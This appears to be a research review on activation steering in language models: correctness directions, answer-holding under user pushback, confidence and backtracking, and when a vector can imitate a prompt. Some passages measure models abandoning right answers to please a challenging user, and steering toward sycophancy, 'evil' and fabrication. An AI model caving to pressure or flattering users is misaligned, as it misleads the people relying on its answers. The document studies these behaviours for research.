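Qwen's integration results look like an exception, because the removal step flipped 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of 50 correct ones. With only 50 correct cases, the true break rate could still be as high as about 7%. Even a direction with no information about errors can be selective if wrong minus signs have smaller leads than correct ones. If the wrong ones lead by 2 points on average and the correct ones by 10, a push of 5 points will flip most of the wrong ones and few of the correct ones.

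Phi-4's leads were large everywhere. In its wrong solutions on determinants, the sign it had written typically led by 17.8 points. With leads this large, the removal step changed almost nothing, even though it reduced the lead of the minus signs there by 8.8 points on average, more than in any other model. The researchers had predicted this failure before they scored the test cases.

Mistral's broken plus signs probably have a different cause. In some models, the steered layers push towards minus, whichever sign the model is about to write. In others, they mostly strengthen the sign that is already more likely. The removal step reverses whatever the layer contributes, so at a strength of 3 it also turns a push towards plus into a push towards minus. This fits Llama's wrong determinant solutions, where 29 of 68 plus signs flipped, but it doesn't explain why none of Llama's correct plus signs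 flipped. Subtracting a fixed vector would instead push every sign towards plus.

These results concern one token at a time, so they don't show how many final answers would have changed. When models wrote freely, solutions at high steering strengths often ended without a readable answer. Persistent steering would probably do more harm than the table suggests, because a solution contains many signs and the vector would act on all of them.

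### Holding to an answer under pushback

Users often question a model's answer without giving a reason. The model may then abandon a right answer, which is usually called caving, or correct a wrong one. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not the answer was right. The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer.

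Lee built a steering direction from questions that the model had first answered correctly. The direction was the average activation just after the challenge when the model kept its answer, minus the average when it gave in. Lee added this direction at one layer from the challenge onwards, whether the first answer had been right or wrong. To save computing time, Lee started the reply with "The answer is (", so the model had to choose a letter without reasoning.

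In Qwen3-4B, a strength of 8 at layer 18 reduced caving from 6.1% of right answers to zero. It also reduced self-correction from 13.8% of wrong answers to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. In Lee's main experiments, this model's first answer was right about 66% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 questions would give these results:

| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Net change after the challenge |
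|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Strength 8 | 0 | 5 | +5 |

Compared with the unsteered model, steering would prevent 40 errors and cause about 42 new ones. The vector has made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they are right or wrong, but a test that measured only caving would show complete success.

Lee tried two other directions to see whether steering could reduce caving without also reducing self-correction. One was the original direction with the component it shared with a direction built from wrong answers removed. The other was built from activations associated with changing a wrong answer. On a plot of caving against self-correction, all three directions moved the model along the same curve as steering strength varied. A selective direction would have moved the model off this curve, reducing caving while keeping self-correction high. Random directions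 had no consistent effect, and neither did steering at layers 24 and 28.

The clear trade-off comes from one small model, and the other models gave much weaker results. In Qwen3-8B, the direction reduced caving from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and random directions of the same length also moved caving and self-correction together. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to reply with a letter, so Lee let it write up to 256 tokens on 300 questions. The direction then did no better than a random one.

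### How much reasoning changes the picture

The trade-off may also depend on limiting the model to short replies. Without steering, when Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens in its reply to the challenge, it caved on 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it caved on 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the longer replies raised self-correction from 21.3% to 49.6% without changing the caving rate.

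Lee also tested whether the activations before the reply contain a common signal for changing an answer. Lee trained a probe to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the probe ranked an abandoned answer above a kept one 57% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% by chance. With full replies, the range was 41% to 60%, and adding the probe did not improve predictions based on the model's confidence in its first answer.

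Lee recorded the activations before the model began its reply, so they were the same in both cases, and the difference must come from the reasoning that followed. A vector might still reduce caving without reducing self-correction if the model had time to reason, but Lee did not steer either Qwen model while it wrote full replies.

An earlier version of this test used cosine similarity instead. The directions for changing right and wrong answers had a cosine of 0.785, but Lee still found cosines between 0.6 and 0.9 after shuffling the labels, which made the groups arbitrary, and withdrew the measurement. Many of the activation's dimensions rise and fall together, so even differences in means between arbitrary groups tend to point along the same few directions. Cosines between directions from different hints also need to be checked against shuffled labels, because 0.785 would look decisive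 against the usual baseline of random vectors.

### Confidence after a proposed answer

Reasoning models often propose an answer, write "Wait" and check it again without a user asking them to. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. The models proposed an answer about eight times per response on average, but in about 87% of responses the answer never changed.

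To find a confidence direction, the researchers stopped the model after a proposed answer and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the activations for 100 high ratings and subtracted the average for 100 low ones. Directions from five datasets had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.85. A direction built from final proposals and earlier ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with the confidence direction in nearby layers, but the two were about equally effective at changing how likely the model was to backtrack.

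The researchers then started from 500 proposed answers per model and added the confidence direction at every token until the response ended, which is persistent steering with a late start. Strength is relative to the average length of the activations. The table shows how many final answers changed per 500. Each count is averaged over four continuations of each proposal, except in the two rows marked with an asterisk, which use one. The rows with a strength of 0 compare two unsteered runs.

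| Model | Strength | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 7.75 | 2.25 | −1.1 |
| | 0.75 | 10.25 | 7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0 | 3 | 7 | +0.8 |
| | 0.25 | 7.5 | 4.5 | −0.6 |
| | 0.75* | 76 | 8 | −13.6 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0 | 8.25 | 5.75 | −0.5 |
| | 0.5 | 9 | 8.75 | 0.0 |
| | 0.75* | 17 | 8 | −1.8 |

At the strengths the researchers chose as best for each model (0.75 for Olmo, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.5 for the distilled model), 12 to 18 answers changed. But 10 to 14 changed between two unsteered runs, so most of these changes may be noise. The steering did work, shortening the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens when the model was not already at its final proposal. Accuracy hardly changed because the extra checking seldom altered the answer.

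High strengths also cause regressions because responses often degenerate and reach the length limit without giving an answer. Qwen lost 13.6 points at a strength of 0.75, and a strength of −0.5 turned 209 right answers wrong and corrected only 3. These regressions are weak evidence about confidence, since the vector kept the model from finishing.

The same tendency to keep an answer appears in the small share of cases where the model could have ended with either a right or a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on questions where the model had also proposed the right answer, in that response or another. Olmo ended with the right answer in 42 of 260 continuations without steering, and in 28 with confidence added. When the proposal was right but another response to the same question had ended wrongly, adding confidence reduced wrong endings from 20 to 11 of 272.

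The distilled model showed the same pattern with smaller differences, while Qwen hardly changed at its lower strength. Subtracting confidence had the opposite effect in Olmo, with 48 recoveries and 24 wrong endings. These differences are small, and each proposal supplied four continuations, so the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Still, the pattern resembles Lee's, with confidence helping a model keep whatever answer it has.

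Steering Olmo at a strength of only 0.1 from the start of the response lowered its average accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval 0.5 to 4.3), but there was no clear loss when steering began after 5,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that early confidence stops the model from reconsidering steps that the rest of the response depends on.

### Steering towards the likelier answer

A vector that makes a model hold to its answers may just increase the probability of whatever was already likely. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that this explains many directions researchers have labelled as correctness, safety or bias.

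An answer basin is the set of all responses that end in the same answer. A response that solves an equation by factoring and one that solves it by completing the square belong to the same basin if both end with 7. The basin's mass, m, is the total probability of its responses. If a model answers 7 in 60% of its responses and 9 in 40%, the two basins have masses of 0.6 and 0.4.

On this account, activations contain a direction that runs from less likely answers to more likely ones. If right answers are usually the likelier ones in a training set, subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones gives nearly the same direction. A vector labeled "correct" would then mostly represent how likely the model was to give an answer.

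For steering, Yu and colleagues add a separate hypothesis. Let m(a) be the mass of answer a before steering and m′(a) its mass afterwards, and define the gain of each answer as

G(a) = ln(m′(a) / m(a))

The log-odds between two answers then change by the difference in their gains:

ln(m′(a) / m′(b)) = ln(m(a) / m(b)) + G(a) − G(b)

Under the hypothesis, if a was more likely than b, positive steering along such a direction makes G(a) greater than G(b), so the likelier answer's lead grows.

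Suppose the model always gives the answer with the largest probability mass. That answer's log-odds against every rival are positive, and steering makes them larger, so the model keeps giving the same answer. As long as the hypothesis holds, steering at any strength corrects no failures and causes no new regressions.

Answers can change if the model samples them at random. Take questions with two options, and suppose that steering doubles the log-odds. The hypothesis doesn't specify this amount, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

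| Probability of the right answer before steering | Probability after steering | Expected change per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | +14 |
| 30% | 16% | −14 |

The failures that steering corrects are mostly on questions the model usually gets right but happened to miss, and the regressions it causes are mostly on questions the model usually gets wrong but happened to get right. Accuracy rises if the corrections outnumber the regressions, but it cannot exceed what the model would achieve by always giving its most likely answer. A user could get close to that accuracy without steering by sampling several responses and taking the most common answer.

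With more than two options, a right answer in second place might become more likely relative to the options below it but less likely relative to the one above. Its probability could rise or fall, but it still wouldn't become the top answer. In long solutions, a model that picks the most likely token at each step doesn't always end up in the largest basin, because a popular answer's probability may be spread over many different solutions. Steering could then correct some answers and spoil others by moving the model into the larger basin.

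Lee's result at a strength of 8 fits this prediction well. The model's first answer was the letter with the highest probability, and steering made the model keep it almost every time. The sign experiment overturned signs that were more probable, but it doesn't contradict the prediction because its direction runs from plus to minus, not from unlikely to likely. However, the vector that Gupta and Gupta used to make a model follow a passage corrected 14 failures and caused no regressions, which would be hard to explain if it had only amplified the answers that were already most probable.

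### How well the evidence supports it

Yu and colleagues tested steering directly on only one model, Gemma 3 4B, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about social bias and one about safety. For each set, they built a vector by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. They then added the same vector on questions where the model had initially favoured the right answer and on questions where it had favoured the wrong one. The right answer gained more probability in the first group, while the wrong answer gained more in the second.

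The hypothesis predicts this reversal, but the result is limited. The researchers measured changes in log-probability, not how many answers flipped. They also built the vectors only from questions on which the right answer was the likelier one. On those questions, "right minus wrong" and "likely minus unlikely" are the same comparison, so the vectors were bound to contain some information about likelihood. A better test of whether a separate correctness direction exists would build the vector from equal numbers of questions where the right answer is likelier and questions where the wrong answer is likelier.

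The evidence from probes is broader, covering four models. Yu and colleagues trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the more likely one. On ARC-Challenge, one such probe chose the right answer 78% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, while ranking the options by the average log-probability of their text gave 50%. Much of what looks like knowledge of correctness in these activations can therefore come from likelihood alone.

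Maths problems fit this pattern less well. On GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, the researchers trained two probes to recognise correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first was trained on questions where the right answer was the most common, and it selected a correct solution for 78.7% of 188 test questions. The second was trained on questions where the right answer was less common than any wrong one, and it selected a correct solution for 70.7%. If the second probe had learned only likelihood, it should have ranked rare answers higher and done much worse, unless the model was usually wrong on the test questions too. The activations may therefore contain some information about correctness beyond likelihood, at least when the model has written out its reasoning.

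## A small model built to test correctness directions

If activations contain information about correctness, steering with that information might fix wrong answers without spoiling right ones. This is hard to test in a large model, because it is rarely clear halfway through a long solution whether the model has gone wrong. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* avoids this problem by using ChainSearch, a number puzzle in which a computer can check every step. The researchers trained a model on the puzzle from scratch and, because it has only 3 million parameters, could test hundreds of combinations of direction, position and strength.

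### A puzzle with dead ends

ChainSearch is based on the numbers round of the television game *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. On each move, it adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of the numbers and replaces them with the result, which must be a positive whole number. It can also write BACK to return to an earlier set of numbers. When it reaches the target, it writes SUCCESS and then the full expression, which counts as right if it equals the target.

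In the paper's main example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. Multiplying 10 by 50 leaves 3, 6, 10, 75 and 500. The target is still reachable, since 500 − 75 = 425.

Multiplying 6 by 75 instead leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. The paper calls this a dead end by mistake, since 425 is still reachable: 10 / 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 / 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. Subtracting 10, 10 and 3 from 450 does lead to a dead end further along the same branch, because it leaves only 50 and 427, and no operation on those gives 425. The mistake may affect only the illustration. If the program that labelled the training data made it too, some of the reachability labels are wrong, but the results for final answers still stand.

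BACK doesn't reliably mark a dead end either. In one training solution with a target of 202, the search reaches 200 with a 2 still available, but goes back and tries two other moves before returning to 200 and adding the 2. These solutions came from a search program that used rules of thumb from human players.

The model first trained on about 6.9 million random sequences of moves, to learn the format and the arithmetic, and then on about 808,000 solutions. It solved 71.12% of 9,000 test problems correctly, which left many right and wrong answers to study.

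### Three ways to build a direction

The researchers labeled each activation by whether the current numbers could still reach the target and, separately, by whether the final answer was right. They then used activations from attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream to build directions at many points in the solution, such as the operator or the result of a move.

They used three methods to find a direction. The first trains a linear probe to separate the two groups of activations and uses the probe's weights as the direction. The second uses the difference between the two groups' means. The third, direct optimisation, freezes the model and trains a vector to make a correct final expression more likely. This third method uses only the final-answer label, because the model never outputs whether a target is reachable.

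Direct optimisation may be less suited to steering than it looks. It trains the vector for its effect on the answer, but the text of the solution stays fixed during training. Training therefore rewards the vector for making the right expression more likely after moves the model has already written, even if those moves failed, and not for leading to better moves.

Because the text is fixed, the training can't produce an improvement that comes from searching differently. This weakens one of the paper's arguments. Other researchers have improved accuracy by steering habits, such as how much a model reflects, and the paper argues that optimising a vector for correct answers should therefore produce those improvements too.

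### How stable the directions are

A general correctness direction should change little from one step of a solution to the next. The researchers measured this stability in five ways. Four measures compare directions at neighbouring positions, across all positions, between the two labels, and between the probe and the difference in means. The fifth is the share of the optimised vector's squared length that lies in the plane containing the probe and difference-in-means directions.

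The measure across all positions looks unfamiliar, but it is just the average cosine similarity between pairs of positions. For K directions of length 1, it is

S = (K × squared length of the average direction − 1) / (K − 1)

To get the squared length of the sum of the directions, multiply every direction by every other and by itself. The K products of a direction with itself are all 1. The other K(K − 1) products are the cosines between different positions, and their average can be called c. Dividing the total by K² gives the squared length of the average direction:

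(K + K(K − 1)c) / K² = (1 + (K − 1)c) / K

Substituting this into the formula gives S = c. For example, if each pair of four directions has a cosine of 0.5, the average of the four has a squared length of 0.625, and S = (4 × 0.625 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

The directions, especially those computed from the difference in means, were most stable in the attention heads. Directions found with the two labels were only partly aligned, with cosines of around 0.5 in the heads. In the residual stream and the MLPs, the optimised vectors were little more similar to the other two directions than random vectors would be.

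High stability could still have little to do with correctness, since Lee's pushback experiments produced high cosines even from shuffled labels. The ChainSearch researchers used random vectors as a baseline for some comparisons but did not repeat the stability measures with shuffled labels.

### What the probe can read

The researchers measured how well the probes predicted correctness using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen solution with a right answer above a randomly chosen one with a wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

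On new problems, the AUROC for the final answer was above 0.5 early in the solution and rose to about 0.94 by the end. The rise was nearly the same when the researchers left out solutions with more than eight BACKs, so unusually long searches don't explain it.

Correctness is easy to predict at the end of a solution, though, because the model has already written SUCCESS and most or all of its expression. The probe may only be detecting an answer that already exists. Early in the solution, the probe may partly be detecting hard problems.

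Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested the second possibility in a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.758 on logic questions. On a second set of 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question and the model's confidence in its tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. But across 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. Difficulty therefore explains some but not all of the signal, although the sample of pairs is small.

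### Steering the attention heads

The directions were most stable in the attention heads, so one might expect steering to work best there. The researchers ran the model on the same 256 problems with and without steering. The table shows three of the results, including the one with the most corrected failures. The p-values come from sign tests on the counts.

| Direction | Corrected failures | New regressions | Net gain | p |
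|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 5 | 4 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.73 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | −4 | 0.34 |

Even the split of 3 to 7 could easily be chance. With ten changed answers, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is 9 to 1 or better. That would be a net gain of at least eight problems, or about 3 percentage points, so a vector that truly added one point would probably go unnoticed.

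The researchers compared steering strengths on only 16 problems per setting, which is too few to find the best one reliably. They planned to use the full set of 16,114 test solutions only for settings that looked promising in the smaller tests.

No method consistently improved answers across 236 conditions and 68,096 comparisons between a steered and an unsteered solution, and this breadth is more convincing than any single result. If the difference in means controlled correctness, reversing it should have reversed its effect, but neither sign was consistently better. Steering the heads that best separated right from wrong answers was no better than steering random heads. The vectors changed the length of solutions and the number of BACKs, but these changes didn't improve the model's searching.

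### Steering more often

The researchers also varied how often they added the direction, testing each setting on 512 problems. Single steering added it once, before the first move. Repeated steering added it before every move. Multipoint steering also added it after each move's result and after each return to an earlier set of numbers.

More frequent steering changed more answers, but most of the additional changes were regressions. Regressions increased most with multipoint steering, which is still less frequent than persistent steering.

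A vector with no connection to correctness could produce the same pattern. A random change seldom repairs a failed solution but can ruin a correct one, since one wrong digit can be enough. At 71% accuracy, there are also more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct, so accuracy falls if the vector spoils right answers at more than about two fifths of the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. Adding the vector more times gives it more chances to disturb a solution that was going well.

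### The same gap in larger models

A four-layer model trained on one puzzle may not represent correctness the way a large language model does. But Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction in a larger model, including probe weights, a difference in means and several trained vectors, and none consistently improved the answers either. One vector raised the model's reward during training, then did no better than a random vector on 12 new tasks. These tests were small, and the directions came from older probes, not from the one that read the first 48 tokens.

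The medical experiments in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and many more questions. The signal there had an accuracy of 71.6%, only 4.9 percentage points above the 66.7% that always guessing the more common class would have scored. Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions the researchers examined in detail. With two of the vectors, it made 2 to 3.6 right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected.

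### Why a readable direction may not steer

A probe's weights can differ from the direction in which activations change with correctness, because the probe may use some activation values only to cancel noise. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both of which include an irrelevant quantity n that varies between questions. Right answers give (1 + n, n) and wrong ones give (n, n). A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which always gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers is (1, 0), because only the first number changes with correctness. Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second number, which the model may need for something else.

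Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two. Their formula is

direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × difference in means

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activation's numbers vary together within each group, and I is the identity matrix. If n has variance 1, the formula gives (1 + λ, −1) in the example. This is close to the probe (1, −1) when λ is small and approaches the direction of the difference in means as λ grows.

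The researchers looked for directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. Probing worked best when λ was about one to three times the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, both directions steered about equally well.

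This can't fully explain the ChainSearch results, because the difference in means failed there too. Another possibility is that the direction records a judgement about the solution but doesn't influence how the model finds one. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a simpler version of Countdown. After each attempt, this model writes either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. Linear probes predicted which it would write, usually with over 90% accuracy. Adding a probe's direction could make the model announce a solution when it had not found one. The paper gives examples without reporting how often this happened, but they show how a direction can change the model's verdict without correcting its arithmetic.

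The direction may also overlap with computation the model needs. In the medical experiments, removing the direction for one kind of reasoning failure corrected 131 answers but made 177 right answers wrong. Removing random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, so the harm was specific to that direction. A small neural network that could change each activation differently did better, correcting 140 answers and making 104 right answers wrong (p = 0.025). This fits the idea that different questions need different changes, as when one ChainSearch problem requires 10 × 50 and the next requires 9 × 12.

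A direction can also steer a model without being readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as translation. In ten cases where such a vector worked, a simple method failed to read the answer from the activations. A more powerful decoder succeeded in five of them, but every decoder tried failed in the other five. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to which directions are worth testing, and a weak score doesn't rule one out.

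The ChainSearch directions separate right solutions from wrong ones, and the researchers never gave the model a hint. A direction built from hints could represent something else, such as a habit of trying large multiplications first, which is a way to search rather than a signal that the search is going well.

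## When adding a vector can reproduce the effect of a prompt

A hint affects later tokens through its stored keys and values. Adding a vector to an existing token changes that token's key and value, so one altered token might be able to reproduce the hint's effect in addition to its own. Zhu and Zhu worked out when this is possible for a single attention head. Their theory covers any text added to a prompt, but they did not test hints about an answer.

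### What an extra token adds

Let q be the current token's query, let kⱼ and vⱼ be the key and value of token j, and let d be how many numbers each key has. Then

weight of token j: aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output of the head = (sum of aⱼ × vⱼ) / (sum of aⱼ)

Suppose each value is a single number. The last token of the question has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and the tokens before it have a total weight of 5 and an average value of 2. The output is (10 + 2) / 7 = 1.71. A hint token with a weight of 3 and a value of 6 would raise it to (10 + 2 + 18) / 10 = 3.

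A researcher can get an output of 3 without the hint token by giving the last token the pair's total weight, 5, and its average value, (2×1 + 3×6) / 5 = 4. The output is then (10 + 20) / 10 = 3.

A single vector r, added to the last token's activation, has to make both changes. Write W_K and W_V for the matrices that turn an activation into a key and a value. Zhu and Zhu prove that an exact match exists if some direction z satisfies

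W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0

Adding z to the token changes how much attention it gets but leaves its value alone. The vector is then

r = aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ) × (hₚ − hₜ) + c × z

where h is an activation, p is the hint token and t is the last token of the question. The first term corrects the value. In the example, the fraction is 3/5, which moves the value three fifths of the way from 1 to 6, to 4. The number c then sets the weight to 5 without disturbing the value.

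The condition is easy to meet because a head's values have far fewer dimensions than the activations, so many directions leave the value unchanged. It fails only if none of those directions affects the attention score. The formula itself is a bigger obstacle. It contains the hint token's own activation and weight, so a researcher has to run the model with the hint to compute r, and the theorem doesn't supply a vector for a question that has no hint.

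### Why the match breaks at later tokens

The vector fits one query, but the next token will have a different query. Suppose the new query doubles the weights of the last token of the question, to 4, and the hint token, to 6, and leaves the other weights unchanged. With the hint, the output is (10 + 4 + 36) / 15 = 3.33. Without the hint, the vector still multiplies the last token's weight by 2.5, to 10, and the output is (10 + 40) / 15, also 3.33.

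Now suppose the new token attends little to the hint, so the weights are 4 and 1. The output is (10 + 4 + 6) / 10 = 2 with the hint, still 3.33 with the vector, and 1.56 with neither. The vector now has four times the effect of the hint, because the hint's influence falls when the model attends to it less, while the vector's influence is part of a token that the model still attends to.

Zhu and Zhu prove that the match survives if the change in the query is at right angles to two vectors. One is the difference between the two tokens' keys, which keeps the ratio of their weights fixed. The other is W_K r, which keeps the multiplier fixed. If keys have 128 numbers, the query can still change freely in 126 or 127 dimensions. This sounds generous, but an arbitrary change will nearly always have some component along the two vectors, so the size of the error matters more:

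error ≤ D/4 × (2e₁ + e₂), and never more than D

D is the largest distance between any two values in the context. The terms e₁ and e₂ measure how far the query has moved along the two sensitive vectors. e₁ is the change in the logarithm of the weight ratio, and e₂ is the change in the logarithm of the multiplier. Both grow at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set where the match is exact.

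In the failed example, the ratio drops from 3/2 to 1/4, so e₁ is ln 6, or 1.79, and e₂ is 0. If all the values lie between 1 and 6, D is 5 and the limit is about 4.5. The actual error is 1.33, so the limit is fairly loose.

### More tokens, more ways to fail

The same condition guarantees a match at one query when the hint has several tokens or the researcher adds the same vector at several positions. Keeping the match as the query changes is harder, because the weights of all these tokens must stay in the same proportions. With m hint tokens and k steered positions, the change in the query may have to be at right angles to as many as m + k vectors.

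Matching a ten-token hint by steering one token would leave at least 117 of 128 dimensions free, while persistent steering over a few hundred tokens could leave none. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so some matches may still be possible, but the theory gives no reason to expect steering more tokens to match a hint better.

Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes normalisation and information about token positions that the theory leaves out. They fitted a vector that imitated a four-token prompt when added to four tokens, then changed the query. The error was very small inside the matching set and grew with distance from it. It also tended to grow as they lengthened the prompt or steered more tokens. The theory seems to describe a real model's attention reasonably well. But Zhu and Zhu chose how to change the query, so the experiment doesn't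 show how far queries drift over a real answer.

The same vector must also work for every head in the layer. A layer might have activations of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads, each with values of 128 numbers. The construction fixes 128 numbers and one attention score per head, so the vector's 4,096 numbers would have to meet 4,128 conditions. Zhu and Zhu give a two-head example in which each head has a vector that works but no vector works for both. In other cases, a vector can still match the prompt's effect on the whole layer, because the layer adds up its heads' outputs and an error in one can cancel an error in another.

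They also solved for a vector that imitated a safety instruction across all the heads in a layer of OLMo. Its cosine similarity with the difference in means between harmless and harmful texts was positive at every layer they evaluated. They call the two directions "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix. The weaker claim is safer because Lee found high cosines even between directions built from shuffled labels.

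### Trading positions for strength

Strong steering at one position can stand in for weak steering at many. Zhu and Zhu show that, to a first approximation, the two have the same effect on a head's output when

strength at one position = strength at many × (attention on the many / attention on the one)

Suppose a researcher adds a vector with a strength of 0.1 at positions that together receive 0.6 of a head's attention. Each position passes on the added vector in proportion to its attention, so the head receives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of it. If one of these positions receives 0.2 of the attention, steering only there would need a strength of 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3 to give the head the same amount.

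This is exact only if the vector does not change the attention scores. If adding it at a strength of 1 also raised a token's score by 1, attention would rise from 0.60 to 0.62 on the group and from 0.20 to 0.25 on the single position. The head would then receive 0.062 and 0.076. The lemma's error bound goes to zero as the vector's effect on the scores goes to zero.

In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 with steering one token at various strengths. On 100 harmful requests, the one-token strength that the formula predicted gave the smallest average error of the strengths they tried.

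However, the right strength changes as the answer gets longer. If the single position's share of attention fell to 0.02 while the steered positions together held 0.8, matching them would take a strength of 4. The lemma also compares only what a token receives from other positions, with its own query held fixed, so it leaves out the effect of adding the vector to the current token, which persistent steering also does. Zhu and Zhu chose strengths by trial for their behavioural tests, in which brief steering often kept much of the control of persistent steering.

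### From one layer to a whole answer

All these results depend on holding the surrounding activations fixed, but in real steering, a vector added at one layer also changes the activations in later layers. It may also change the next word, and then the steered and prompted models are continuing different texts. Zhu and Zhu suggest that one could look for a separate vector at each layer, but they do not claim that a vector and a prompt are equivalent when the model writes freely.

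An experiment by Shih and colleagues suggests that a change at one layer may reproduce very little of a prompt's effect. In prompts with scrambled examples, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the same prompt with correct examples. When they replaced it at one layer and every later layer, both Qwen and Llama preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. When they replaced it only at the first of these layers, Qwen's gain was 1.4% as large and Llama showed no clear gain.

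A likely reason for the failure is that the last token kept attending to the scrambled examples in the later layers. A poor choice of direction can't explain it, because the replacement was exactly what the better prompt had produced at that point. The researchers tested only one fairly early layer per model, and a later one would leave fewer layers in which the token could attend to those examples.

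A single edit can be enough when the model stores the information it needs in one place. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after each move, then altered the activation at a written state without changing the visible text. On two versions of the puzzle, the next state the model wrote followed from the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. The information from a hint may seldom be in one place like this, since a model can use any part of the hint at any layer.

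*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that it is practically impossible for steering to match a prompt's whole activations exactly. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, which can produce only a finite number of activations in a continuous space, so a steered activation will almost surely differ from all of them. Even if a researcher chose the vector to match one of them exactly, the activation at the next token would almost surely not match.

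This doesn't contradict Zhu and Zhu, because different activations can give a head the same output. It also doesn't rule out a prompt that works almost identically, because the proof is only about exact matches.

### Imitating a prompt token by token

A vector could reproduce a prompt's effect more closely if its strength varied from one token to the next. *Steer Like the LLM* tests this by measuring how much a prompt changes the activations at each token. The researchers had a model write responses under an instruction, for example to flatter the user, then ran the same responses through the model without the instruction and compared the activations. The difference was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery, and close to zero at many other tokens.

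They imitated this pattern with the rule

new activation = old activation + strength × λ × direction

λ = max(0, w · old activation + b)

Training adjusts the direction, the vector w and the number b so that the steered activations match the prompted ones, using only responses in which the prompt worked. ASH instead trains its vector on the model's output probabilities and applies it at the same strength at every token.

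The table gives average scores for three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up), with each steering method at the same level of coherence as prompting. Another language model scored the responses out of 100. The trained vectors in the table were all optimized to match activations.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
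| Trained, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength helped at a single layer but made little difference when every layer had its own vector. The researchers think later layers move the effect of a fixed vector to the tokens where it is needed. Steering every layer mattered more than varying the strength, which fits the result from Shih and colleagues.

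Steering the smaller Llama model for sycophancy at one layer moved that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, although activations in later layers came closer. Steering at all layers with varying strength brought activations from layer 10 onwards closer to the prompted ones than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. One direction per layer can therefore capture most of what some prompts do. These experiments measured traits, not correct answers, so they don't show whether steering corrects failures or causes new regressions.

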